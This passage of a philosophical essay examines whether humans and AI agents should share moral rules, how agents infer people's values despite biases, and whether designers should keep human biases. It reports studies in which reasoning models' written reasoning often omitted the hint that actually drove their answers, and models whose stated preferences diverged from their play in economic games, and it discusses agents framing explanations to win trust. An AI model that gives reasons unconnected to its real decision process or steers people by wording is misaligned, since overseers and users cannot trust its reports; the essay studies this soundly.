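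The second step is open to dispute. Véliz would accept it, but Semler thinks a machine could be a moral agent without being conscious. If Semler is right, prohibitions would presumably bind such a machine as they bind people, and the argument would apply only to simpler machines.

The first step also assumes that a prohibition is mainly about the person who might break it. On Quinn's account, the prohibition protects the victim's say over his own body and life. It makes little difference to the victim whether a surgeon takes his organs or a hospital sends a machine to do it. He has no complaint against a landslide, but a machine differs from a landslide because people build and deploy it.

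### Equal agents in unequal roles

If some machines become moral agents, it might seem that they should be allowed to do any job a person does. Semler calls this view Indifference. It holds that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker. The argument for it starts with two human doctors who are equally good at medicine and at moral judgment. We have no reason to prefer either. Preferring a human doctor to an equally good machine then looks like speciesism, favouring someone merely for being human.

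Semler rejects Indifference without claiming that humans decide better. She points to two differences that come from consciousness. Unlike people, a machine that experiences nothing cannot be wronged, and it has at most something that functions like emotions. She argues that these differences matter in relationships and for some forms of responsibility. For example, a family might want the doctor who decides to stop treatment to be someone who can feel how serious the decision is, even if a machine would decide the same way.

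Semler's argument could make the aversion that Bigman and Gray found more reasonable than it looks, since their participants also cared about whether the decider could feel. But the argument covers only some decisions, and their participants objected to machines in all four settings. It is also about who should decide, so a hospital could reserve a decision for humans and still hold humans and machines to the same standard in every decision that either is allowed to make.

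### The case for one set of rules

Hospitals, courts and roads work partly because people know what to expect from each other. A pedestrian at a crossing cannot always tell whether a person or a computer is driving the approaching car. If the two followed different rules about whom to endanger, she would need to know which was driving to judge her risk.

Separate rules would also invite abuse, because anyone who wanted a result that people are forbidden to bring about would have a reason to hand the task to a machine. For example, if it would be wrong for a manager to evict a sick tenant, the manager could buy software to do it. Meier and colleagues found that blame for one party reduced blame for the other, whether the parties were humans or machines. People might therefore blame the manager less if they also blamed the software, even though software can't pay compensation or go to prison.

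The argument is strongest for rules that protect people from harm. The same rule can still require machines and people to behave differently, because their abilities differ. "Drive no faster than you can stop within the distance you can see" applies to everyone, but a car that detects obstacles in the dark and brakes within a tenth of a second may go faster at night than a human driver. Similarly, a rule against taking avoidable risks might require a machine to compare every patient on the waiting list, because it can, but require only an honest judgment from a surgeon at three in the morning.

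### Duties that come with a role

People already live under rules that vary with their roles. A boss may give orders to an employee, for example, but not vice versa. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI systems. They describe relationships in terms of four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Each kind of relationship calls for some of these and rules out others, so conduct that is proper between friends may be improper between colleagues.

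In their main example, a user tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss her personal life and suggests she look for help elsewhere. Whether this reply is acceptable depends on the chatbot's purpose, not just on its being a machine. The reply may be a sensible limit for a chatbot that teaches mathematics, but it is a serious failure for one that screens people for mental health problems.

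Roles also help explain when people welcome impartiality. Myers and Everett describe earlier studies in which people who favoured the greater good over those close to them seemed worse friends but better political leaders. In an experiment with 23,000 people in 22 countries, leaders gained trust when they endorsed sending medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. People would want impartiality from a system that allocates donor hearts, but the same impartiality may make an advisor on family matters seem cold.

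Earp and colleagues do not assume that the norms of a human role apply unchanged to an AI in that role. AI systems probably lack conscious experience and don't get tired, which affects how well they can fill a role. Exhaustion is a good excuse for a friend to end a call at two in the morning, but not for a companion chatbot. However, a chatbot that is always available may also make its user dependent on it or lead her to expect too much of her human friends.

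Human-AI relationships are also "layered", because a company shapes how the system treats the user. A user may treat a chatbot as a loyal friend while the company designs it to keep her subscribed. A system's role can't determine its obligations until someone has decided what that role is, and the company and the user may disagree. Nor can a role justify every act. If it is wrong to kill one patient for his organs, it is still wrong when the killer is called an "allocation system".

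### Two drivers on the same road

Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches five people on a crossing. It can stay on course and kill them, or swerve onto the pavement and kill one man. A woman is driving one such car and software another. Under different standards for people and software, of the kind that Talbot, Jenkins and Purves's argument suggests, and assuming a strict prohibition on killing, the woman must stay on course and the software should swerve, so the man would be killed only if the software were driving.

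If this happened 100 times a year and software drove half the cars, the totals would be:

| Rule | Deaths on the crossing | Deaths on the pavement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on course | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Only software swerves | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Everyone swerves | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A defender of two standards can say that the middle rule saves 200 lives a year without requiring any driver to kill. A consequentialist will ask why another 200 people should die so that human drivers don't have to kill anyone. The man on the pavement can ask the engineers why they programmed cars to drive at him, and they can't answer that software has no duties, because they wrote the rule.

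They have a better answer if nobody knows in advance who will be where. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a five in six chance of dying if the car stays on course and a one in six chance if it swerves. Everyone would then prefer that the car swerve, as with Ritov and Baron's randomly chosen victims. The answer fails if the risk always falls on the same people, such as the residents of a street with narrow pavements.

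This reasoning depends on choosing a rule in advance, and it would apply equally to a government writing rules for human drivers. It also conflicts with how Chen and Xie's participants reacted: they became more reluctant when engineers set the rule beforehand. The participants may have been thinking of the one miner on the side rail rather than everyone who might someday stand there.

Even if a single standard applied to people and artificial agents, the amount of blame could differ. If swerving is right, a driver who freezes has done the wrong thing, but most people would excuse her because she had less than a second to react. Engineers who chose the same outcome after months of meetings would not have that excuse.

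Partiality is harder to fit into one rule. Suppose a mother is driving and can avoid the five only by hitting a wall, which would kill her daughter in the passenger seat. Many people would forgive her if she could not do it, and Williams's defence of partiality suggests that she may not need forgiveness. Bigman and Gray cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which people wanted self-driving cars to save the greatest number, except when they were in the driver's seat. A car that protected its owner's family would be acting like a loyal chauffeur, but it would also be one of thousands of identical cars on public roads, each putting its own passengers ahead of everyone else.

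## Can people and agents with different biases understand each other's moral reasons?

People and machines could live under the same rules and still misread each other's reasons for following or breaking them. It is possible to understand someone's reasons without accepting them. An atheist can understand why an observant Jew leaves his phone off on the Sabbath if she sees why it makes sense from his point of view and can predict when he would make an exception. An agent needs this understanding to serve people well, and people need it to judge how much to trust an agent.

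### The parent who refuses

The parent in the vaccine example gives double weight to deaths she causes, so she refuses a vaccine that kills 6 children in 10,000 even though the disease kills 10. An observer who knows this can see that she has ordinary concern for her child. An agent that assumes people are unbiased has to conclude instead that she has the figures wrong or doesn't much care whether her child lives.

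A made-up example shows how far apart the two readings are. Suppose that out of 100 parents, 60 weigh all deaths equally and vaccinate, 30 give double weight to deaths they cause and refuse, and 8 refuse because they think the vaccine is deadlier than the disease. The last 2 are indifferent and toss a coin, so one of them refuses. The double weight explains 30 of the 39 refusals, and an observer who knows these figures puts the chance that a refusing parent is indifferent below 3 percent. An agent that leaves out the double weight considers only the causes of the other 9 refusals, so it puts the chance of a false belief at 89 percent and the chance of indifference at 11 percent.

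More evidence can make the agent's interpretation of the parent worse. If she recites the correct figures, the observer becomes 97 percent sure that she has the double weight, but the agent can no longer attribute her choice to a false belief, and its only other explanation is indifference. Clinic software that reasoned this way might first send her leaflets and later report her for neglect.

The agent could avoid this without sharing her bias, as long as it allowed for the possibility that she has one.

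### Alice and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that makes this kind of allowance. It models many imaginary people with different preferences, beliefs and biases, calculates how likely each would be to do what the real person did, and gives more weight to those more likely to have done it.

The bias in their examples is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person values a delayed reward much less than an immediate one but hardly distinguishes between two distant dates. In a simple version, she divides each reward by one plus the number of days she must wait. She then takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, because the 110 is worth only 55 to her now. But she prefers 110 dollars in 31 days (worth 3.44 now) to 100 in 30 days (worth 3.23), until the thirtieth day arrives and she switches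 to the 100.

Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A program that treats all departures from good planning as random errors has trouble explaining either choice. Evans and colleagues' program, which allows for biased planning, can infer that both women prefer the café and that only Beth foresaw the temptation. In another case, someone ate doughnuts two times out of three, and the program still estimated a 59 percent chance that she preferred the café. If it had not allowed for bias, it would have inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

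Evans and colleagues compared the program with people. Of 50 people who saw the three occasions, 54 percent thought she preferred the café. With so few people, this is hard to tell from an even split, but it does suggest that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what she values most. In a separate experiment with 120 people, participants found it most plausible that Alice took her route because she gave in to temptation, and that Beth took hers to avoid it.

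A program could estimate the parent's extra weight on caused deaths, *k*, in the same way. Suppose she knows the figures and cares about her child. If she refuses a vaccine that causes 6 deaths in 10,000, *k* is above about 1.7. If she would accept one that causes 4, *k* is below 2.5. Close decisions are the most informative, since nearly every caring parent accepts a very safe vaccine.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result, that people's yes-or-no decisions reveal more about their preferences when they decide under uncertainty. When a test leaves no doubt, any doctor treats the sick patient and sends the healthy one home. Only doubtful cases reveal how she weighs treating a healthy patient against sending a sick one home. The paper also shows that such cases can reveal a person's exact preferences even when she doesn't decide optimally.

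But another parent might weigh all deaths equally and believe that every vaccine is twice as deadly as it is. She would accept and refuse the same vaccines as the first parent, so an agent could never tell from their choices which of them it is dealing with.

### Values that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which records how much she values things, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any values whatsoever, some planner produces the behaviour that the observer saw. So even someone who knew what the parent would do in every possible situation could not rule out any of these explanations:

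- She loves her child and gives double weight to deaths she causes.
- She plans perfectly, and what she values is doing exactly what she does, including refusing this vaccine.
- She values nothing and acts by reflex.
- She wants her child to come to harm and gets every decision backwards.

The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. The second and third explanations are about as short as any that fit, because each needs little more than a record of her behaviour. The fourth is about as long as the first, because it only reverses the sign of both her values and her planning.

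The sensible explanation is probably longer than the second and third because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The whole result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined precisely what counts as reasonable.

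They conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. It cannot get these from observation alone. Asking the parent doesn't avoid the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. Her answer helps only if the agent assumes that she is mostly sincere and knows her own mind. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

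Designers can easily rule out the worst explanations by telling the agent that parents usually love their children, but it is much harder to decide whether the double weight belongs in *p*, as a bias, or in *R*, as a moral conviction. If it is a bias, the parent's own values favour vaccinating, and an agent acting for her should recommend the vaccine. If it is a moral conviction, the agent should respect her refusal. Her behaviour is the same either way, so an agent could predict every choice she makes and still not know what she would want it to do. Consequentialists and deontologists disagree about the same question, and more data about parents will not resolve their disagreement.

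### Predicting people and monkeys

Language models learn what to expect of people from text and later training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested those expectations in models from 2024. They asked the models to predict what people chose in 9,831 problems, each a choice between gambles, such as 5 dollars for certain or a 50 percent chance of 10 dollars. At least 15 people had already answered each problem.

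When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the higher average payoff. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and moderately, at 0.61, with GPT-4o's predictions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to the humans' real choices than its predictions about humans had been.

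In a second task, models inferred what someone liked from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences almost matched people's, with a correlation of 0.97. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people also expect others to be more rational than they really are. The parent's neighbours might therefore misjudge her much as the agent does. These experiments involved money and objects rather than moral choices, and avoiding a risky gamble isn't necessarily irrational.

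The models in that study are old, and later work doesn't settle whether newer ones still make the same mistake. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models become larger or more advanced, their answers become more human-like in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. These results are about the models' own choices, and a model could choose like a person and still predict people's choices badly.

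Models can also read too much into a choice. In an experiment from *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), people chose 28 units of a currency called Tenits over 26 of another called Tanas. GPT-4o concluded every time that they preferred Tenits, although they may have just wanted the larger number. An agent that made this mistake about the parent might decide that she dislikes vaccines themselves and stop offering her even the safest ones.

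### Guessing who wrote the answer

People face the opposite problem when they try to understand a machine's moral reasons. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 answered 60 moral and everyday questions with a yes or no and a short justification. Another 230 people each read about 45 of the answers, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and with its justification.

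Readers identified the writer correctly 64 percent of the time with the earlier model and 71 percent with the later one, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. They relied heavily on style. The models wrote longer answers with fewer typing errors, said "I" less often and tended to repeat the question's wording. One reply began by saying it was "not appropriate" to leave an injured man by the road to protect a car's leather upholstery.

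The readers agreed more with human answers on everyday questions. On dilemmas about harming someone personally, such as pushing a man off a footbridge, they agreed more with the models' answers, though the difference was clear only for the later model. Garcia and colleagues suggest that readers found the models' answers better reasoned. A simpler explanation is that readers preferred the later model's verdicts. It endorsed these acts less often than people did, and the agreement score counted the verdict as well as the justification. Readers who oppose pushing the man would agree with an answer that opposes it, even if they thought little of its reasons.

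Readers agreed less with an answer when they believed a machine had written it, whether or not one had. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But they didn't tell readers who had written the answers, so readers may instead have attributed answers they disliked to a machine. In a further test, the researchers shortened the earlier model's answers and added typing errors. Readers then found the machine harder to detect, but they still agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written.

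Readers also took words such as "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of a machine, although the models were no more utilitarian than the people. People who expect machines to calculate like economists are making a similar mistake to agents that expect this of people. The data come from early 2024 and the models were already old then, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current systems. Readers can also agree with a justification without understanding how the machine reached its answer.

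### Reasons that did not drive the answer

A machine's stated reasons help people understand it only if those reasons reflect what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent.

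These questions mostly tested knowledge, and both models date from early 2025. But moral answers can also have causes that no one would give as a reason. Oh and Demberg found that Llama 2 chose the option labelled "(B)" almost every time, so no moral argument it gave for that option could have determined its choice.

People also explain their choices without mentioning what influenced them. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. But people have some experience of what distorts human judgment. A patient can suspect that a surgeon is tired or proud, but is unlikely to suspect that the letter B influenced a machine's choice.

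A model's stated preferences can also be a poor guide to its behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers and used the estimates to predict how they would play several economic games. All the models won more for themselves than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Both left their partner with little, although their answers had pointed to a fairly even split.

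Outcomes can also mislead. In two other games the partner did better, but the models' choices still implied almost no concern for the partner. A player can help a partner while pursuing its own gain, so testing whether a model cares about fairness would require cases where being fair reduces that gain.

A model may make the same choice as a person for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between standard and premium versions of products. Like people, all 12 chose the premium version more often when the purchase sounded like a treat than when it sounded like a routine errand.

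According to one theory of human choice, this happens because people shopping for a treat pay more attention to quality and less to price. Sun and colleagues could test this in ten models, and only 26 percent of the combinations of model and context showed both changes. If the theory is right about people, the models usually reach the same choices in some other way. Someone who expected a model to keep choosing as she would might then be wrong when prices changed. Shopping is very different from moral judgment, but people could make the same mistake about a model that shares their verdict on the trolley problem.

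### Knowing what counts as cruel

The obstacles discussed so far are missing knowledge and unreliable reports, which better models and tests could reduce. Some philosophers have given reasons why an outsider might fail to understand human morality at a deeper level. Whether these reasons apply to an unbiased agent depends on whether it lacks only human biases or also human concerns, such as caring whether anyone suffers.

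In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell asked whether an outsider could learn to use a community's moral words without seeing the point of them. On the view he opposed, "cruel" combines a plain description with disapproval, so an outsider could learn the description and apply the word correctly without knowing why people disapprove.

McDowell doubted that such a description has to exist. Pulling the wings off a fly is cruel, and so is reading a girl's diary aloud to her classmates, but the two acts have little in common physically. Perhaps only someone who understands why people object to cruelty can see what unites them. Without that understanding, the outsider could memorise old examples but would not know how to apply the word "cruel" to new ones. McDowell thought the outsider had to try to make sense of the community's attitude from the inside, but did not have to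 share it.

This argument applies to agents that lack human concerns, not to those that lack only human biases. An agent without omission bias or susceptibility to framing effects can still understand what is bad about humiliation. Removing partiality is riskier, because an agent that regarded every attachment as a mistake might not understand why betraying a friend is worse than disappointing a stranger. But an agent could make its own decisions impartially and still understand what friendship means to people.

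Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples. If people can then apply those words to new cases, the examples must share some pattern, however complicated, and an outsider could in principle learn it too. Language models give this objection some support. Kirgis found that they ranked moral offences in roughly the same order as people did, even though few philosophers would say that the models care about the victims.

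A defender of McDowell can reply that the models learned the pattern from text written by people who already grasped it. A better test would use customs and insults that appeared after the training data ended. If models applied "cruel" to those as reliably as people do, it would be hard to maintain that using the word correctly requires seeing its point.

### Resentment and treatment

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) suggests another way understanding might fail. Strawson observed that people care a great deal whether others act towards them with goodwill, ill will or indifference. People respond to these attitudes with resentment, gratitude or forgiveness, and in doing so treat each other as participants in a relationship. They can also take what he called the objective attitude, seeing someone as a case to manage, treat or train. People take it towards very young children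 and the severely mentally ill, and sometimes towards anyone when they want a rest from the strain of involvement.

An agent that has learned the parent's *k* could easily take the objective attitude towards her. It might find the wording that gets her to accept the vaccine, and never consider that she may have a point about causing deaths. Even if it predicted her very well and she was glad afterwards that her child was safe, she could reasonably complain that it had steered her decision without answering her objection. An agent that told her why it counted all deaths equally, and could change its recommendation in response to her reply, would come closer to treating her as a participant.

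Lacking omission bias would not stop an agent from holding wrongs against people, and lacking self-interest might not either. An agent that wants nothing for itself might never resent an injury, but Strawson also described indignation, which people feel on behalf of others. An agent could not hold wrongs against people if it had no concern for whether they treat each other with goodwill. It could report that a doctor had lied to a patient, and even classify the lie as wrong, without holding it against the doctor. Whether an agent must feel something to hold the lie against the doctor is the question on which Véliz and Semler disagree.

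### Habits and surprises

In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, Delacroix (2018) argues that even if an agent started out with human values, its values would drift away from ours. In her view, ethics is always unfinished, so what matters is how an agent's outlook changes. People hold many of their moral views as unconscious habits rooted in the body and the emotions, so breaking one takes effort and can feel like a loss.

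Habits also allow people to be deeply surprised, because without settled expectations nothing could upset their understanding of the world. Delacroix quotes G. K. Chesterton on court officials who have grown so used to their work that they no longer see the prisoner as a person. An encounter that breaks through such a habit can start moral change.

A machine can detect an unexpected event and update its model, but Delacroix doubts that it could have habits of this kind. Without them, the event would not affect it in a comparable way. She expects the machine to change by calculation, and human and machine outlooks to diverge until neither side can understand the other. She thinks machines would be moving in a different direction from us, so engineers could not solve the problem by slowing them down, as they could if machines were merely ahead.

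This argument comes closest to being about bias. A designer might well want to remove the inertia of habit, since it keeps people attached to practices they would reject on reflection. But the argument is a forecast without data, and it assumes that different ways of changing lead to different conclusions. One person may stop eating meat after reading Singer and another after visiting a slaughterhouse, and they have no trouble understanding each other. Language models also differ from the machines Delacroix had in mind, because developers keep training them on new human writing. This could keep bringing their outlook back towards ours, at least while people write most of the text.

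According to Delacroix, the philosopher Regina Rini compares artificial agents to teenagers and would accept moral decisions from machines that no human finds acceptable, as long as the machines can give intelligible reasons for them. Delacroix would tolerate this in teenagers but not in machines.

Rini's condition is also weaker than it looks, because Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a model can give an intelligible reason that had little influence on its decision. A stricter condition would require that people can use the agent's reasons to predict what it will do in the next case. An agent that counts all deaths equally could meet it. The parent may think the agent is wrong to recommend a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000, but once it has explained its reasoning, she can predict that it will advise against one that kills 12 in 10,000.

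## Should designers keep some human biases?

Making an agent easier to understand is a weak reason to keep a human bias. A parent who gives double weight to deaths she causes would easily understand an agent that did the same, but she can also learn to predict an agent without that bias once it explains its reasoning. The more serious arguments for keeping human tendencies are based on the claim that an agent would make worse decisions without them.

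### Rules of thumb in an uncertain world

In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple heuristics can give better results than fuller calculation, as well as quicker ones. He uses the decision theorist Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, the decision-maker knows every option, every possible outcome and how likely each outcome is. A lottery is a small world, and so is the trolley problem, because the reader is told who will die under each choice. In a large world, some of this is unknown, so a calculation has to use estimates, and errors in those estimates can make its result worse than that of a crude rule.

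The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of dividing money optimally among investments, but he divided his own retirement investments equally. In later tests, equal division performed better than his method, even though the method used ten years of stock data. With 50 investments, the method would have needed about 500 years of data to outperform equal division.

With donor hearts, too, a surgeon's crude rule could be more accurate than a program's estimates. Suppose the risk that a transplant patient dies is 10 percent on average, but is typically 2 percentage points higher or lower for any one type of donor. A surgeon who assumes 10 percent for every type is typically off by 2 points. A program estimates the risk for each type from *n* past operations, and its estimates are typically off by √(0.1 × 0.9/*n*) because of chance. With 100 operations per type, that is 3 points,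 so the surgeon is more accurate. The program becomes more accurate only after about 225 operations of each type.

A better program would combine the two, giving the surgeon's 10 percent a weight of about two-thirds and its own estimate a weight of one-third. After 100 operations, it would typically be wrong by only 1.7 percentage points. So the heuristic beats a calculation that ignores how unreliable its own estimates are, but not one that allows for this. Gigerenzer could reply that in a large world nobody knows how much donor types differ, so nobody can set the weights. In that case, treating all types alike may be the best anyone can do.

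These examples are about predicting facts, so they support letting a moral agent use simple rules to estimate risks. They don't show whether the agent should give double weight to a death it causes. Gigerenzer (2008) writes in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* that heuristics "are not normative ideals". He wants to explain how people behave and help them reach their goals, not to say what those goals should be.

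Gigerenzer's main moral example involves a tendency closely related to omission bias. When he wrote, about 28 percent of Americans and 12 percent of Germans had signed up as organ donors, while 99.9 percent of people in France and Austria were potential donors. French and Austrian law presumed consent, but Americans and Germans had to opt in. He thinks most people in all four countries followed the same heuristic: "If there is a default, do nothing about it." Lack of information does not seem to explain the difference, since a Dutch campaign sent 12 million letters to a population of 16 million with almost no effect. In an online experiment, more than 80 percent of Americans ended up as donors when that was the default, about twice as many as when it was not.

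Gigerenzer suggests that following defaults helps a group to coordinate, which may be a good reason for people to do it, but the results depend on who sets the default. The same habit makes organs available in Austria, where consent is presumed, and leaves patients waiting in Germany, where donors must opt in. The difference in actual donations is smaller than the difference in potential donors. One study he cites put donation rates 25 to 30 percent higher in countries that presume consent, after allowing for other factors. An agent with this habit would likewise leave its moral decisions to whoever configured its starting state. Gigerenzer advises changing the law rather than people's minds, since laws are easier to change, but a machine's designers can change both its defaults and its tendency to follow them.

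### Putting biases in on purpose

Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, propose that engineers copy human cognitive biases into learning systems. They note that no system can learn from examples without making assumptions about cases it has not seen. Infinitely many curves pass through any five points on a graph, so a program that predicts the sixth must prefer some curves to others. Engineers call such a preference an inductive bias. Fabi and Hagendorff suggest taking more of these preferences from human psychology, especially for systems that have little data and work in changing environments. They expect little benefit in stable environments with plenty of data, such as chess.

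Their clearest example is a spam filter built by Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa, which used two human habits of thought. People who learn that *a* implies *b* tend to assume that *b* also implies *a*. This is a logical mistake but often a useful guess. For example, if spam usually mentions prizes, an email that mentions a prize may well be spam. People also assume that a thing with one name does not have another, so something called a penguin can't be a rabbit. With both habits built in, the filter beat existing methods on small and biased sets of emails.

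Fabi and Hagendorff also cite forecasting. A simple rule that relied on the most recent data tracked flu better than a Google model that used 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries. Simple and complex methods can also work together, as when the winner of one large forecasting competition combined a neural network with a simple technique that gives recent data more weight.

This evidence shows that simplifying assumptions can help a system learn. It gives less support to copying human biases, because Fabi and Hagendorff use the word "bias" for almost any tendency, preset or departure from a standard. They even count randomly switching off parts of a neural network during training, which stops it from memorising its examples. None of their examples tests a moral tendency such as omission bias or partiality.

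Shortcuts can also fail badly. One network learned to classify X-rays by a metal marker on one hospital's scans, and it failed completely on scans from another hospital. Fabi and Hagendorff reply that the shortcut was reasonable given the network's data, and that the fault lay with the people who chose the data. Even if they are right about who is to blame, the network would still misdiagnose patients at the second hospital.

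Their other proposal is to choose training data on ethical grounds. Self-driving cars would learn only from safe and considerate drivers, and language models mainly from carefully edited text. An online shop would base its recommendations on customers who care about health and the environment. This makes sense where people agree on what good behaviour is, since a car that learns from all drivers also learns from those who follow too closely.

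Selecting the good examples is difficult. Fabi and Hagendorff suggest using traits that predict risky driving, including being young, male, on a low income or in poor mental health. This might exclude a careful 20-year-old because of other people's accidents. They also mention signs in the driving itself, such as improper following, and designers could rely on these alone. Selecting people for their moral judgment would be harder, because a designer who thinks omission bias is an error would choose different people from one who thinks it is a principle.

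Fabi and Hagendorff call their ideas tentative and sometimes speculative, and they say heuristics are not always better. Copying human biases would also mean losing the viewpoint Gudmunsen hoped to get from machines, one that does not share our errors.

### Knowing a bias without sharing it

An agent can account for a human bias without sharing it. Evans and colleagues' program did this when it inferred why Alice went into the doughnut shop.

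Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, put more emphasis on this kind of understanding. They want AI systems that "model, understand and possibly replicate" human biases. From about 200 biases in the literature, they pick 20 that seem relevant to AI and sort them by stage, from how people receive information to how they decide. They ask, for example, whether a system could notice that a user is overvaluing immediate rewards and help her resist doing so, or make up for her excessive fear of risk. Like Fabi and Hagendorff, they also consider building biases into algorithms, one of the three research areas in *BIASeD*, and they cite the same spam filter.

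A system that models a user's biases can use them to help or harm her. Gulati and colleagues point out that casinos and the makers of addictive apps already exploit human biases, and they want to move "from manipulation to collaboration". But they also ask whether AI systems could learn to frame explanations in ways that increase people's trust. If a wording increases trust whether or not the advice is good, using it is manipulation, even when the designer means well.

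An advisor that accounts for framing effects could instead tell a patient that out of 100 people who have the operation, 90 survive and 10 die. Giving both figures could reduce the effect of the wording on her decision without steering her towards either choice, though this would need testing.

### Is a debiased system neutral?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question whether developers should remove cognitive biases from language models at all. Their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, is a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and reports no experiment. They note that researchers broadly agree on reducing social stereotypes in these models, but have started to reduce cognitive biases without a similar discussion. They think the work on cognitive biases rests on two doubtful assumptions.

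The first is that cognitive biases do not help us think. Dentella and colleagues discuss the framing effect, which leads most people to prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate. They accept that this preference goes against logic, but argue that people's knowledge, beliefs and circumstances also shape their attitudes. A doctor might describe a treatment positively in light of the alternatives, to give the patient some hope while deciding.

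The second assumption is that a system without biases is neutral. They imagine a self-driving car heading towards three pedestrians. If it turns left, it will hit only one. A car with a bias towards inaction keeps going, but neither option is neutral. To correct the bias, someone has to decide what the car should do instead. They add that people already trust automated tools too much, and that describing a tool as free of bias could make this worse.

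Keeping a human bias is no more neutral than removing it. For example, a company is still choosing who gets hit if it notices that its self-driving cars never swerve and leaves them that way.

Their defence of the framing effect is less convincing. Suppose two patients with the same illness, chances and wishes each ask an advisor whether to have an operation. The advisor recommends it to the patient who has heard that 90 in 100 patients survive, but advises the patient who has heard that 10 in 100 die against it. No consequentialist or deontological principle justifies this difference, and neither does loyalty to either patient. The advisor fails the consistency test and is defective on nearly any moral view.

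The doctor's kind choice of words doesn't change this, because she can decide that the operation is the better option and then think about how to describe it to a frightened patient. An advisor can do the same, as long as its recommendation doesn't depend on the description. The one exception is that a doctor who chooses to say "90 percent survive" may be hinting that she favours the operation, and her opinion is evidence. An advisor should treat her wording as evidence of that opinion, but not if the sentence came from a standard form.

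Dentella and colleagues see two options for developers, who could try to remove all cognitive biases or keep those that work well in practice. The second option requires someone to decide what counts as working well, and the answer may differ between cultures, age groups or clinical groups. The researchers don't choose between the options, and they doubt that either would produce an objective AI. But a designer who thinks two identical patients should get the same advice has enough reason to remove framing effects, even if the machine won't be perfectly objective.

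### When one error offsets another

A bias can also be useful when it offsets another error in the agent. Suppose an agent believes that an action will save 12 people and kill 10, but it will save only 8. If the agent counts all deaths equally, it acts because 12 is more than 10, and two more people die than are saved. If it has an omission bias and counts deaths it causes double, it compares 12 with 20 and does nothing, which is the better result.

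Gigerenzer cites a general version of this point from economics, the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey set out in 1956. When a system falls short of the ideal in several ways, removing one fault can improve the outcome, worsen it, or leave it unchanged. Removing omission bias from an agent that overestimates the benefits of acting could therefore make the agent more dangerous.

But the bias helps only in some cases. Suppose the agent always overestimates by 50% how many people it will save, and acting always kills 10 people. The table compares an agent that counts all deaths equally (*k* = 1) with one that gives double weight to the deaths it causes (*k* = 2).

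| People really saved | People the agent expects to save | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Choice with fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | Does nothing | Does nothing | Do nothing |
| 8 | 12 | Acts | Does nothing | Do nothing |
| 12 | 18 | Acts | Does nothing | Act |
| 14 | 21 | Acts | Acts | Act |

The double weight prevents a net loss of two lives when the action would save 8, but it causes a net loss of two when the action would save 12. More generally, the first agent wrongly acts when the actual number of lives saved would be between 6.7 and 10, and the second wrongly holds back when it would be between 10 and 13.3. If every number from 0 to 20 were equally likely, the two agents would do equally badly on average.

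A weight of 1.5 would cancel the error exactly. But designers could choose that weight only if they knew that the agent overestimates by half, and then they could correct its estimates directly. After that correction, any extra weight would lead to more deaths. With accurate estimates and *k* = 2, the agent would refuse to save 18 people if saving them meant that 10 others would die.

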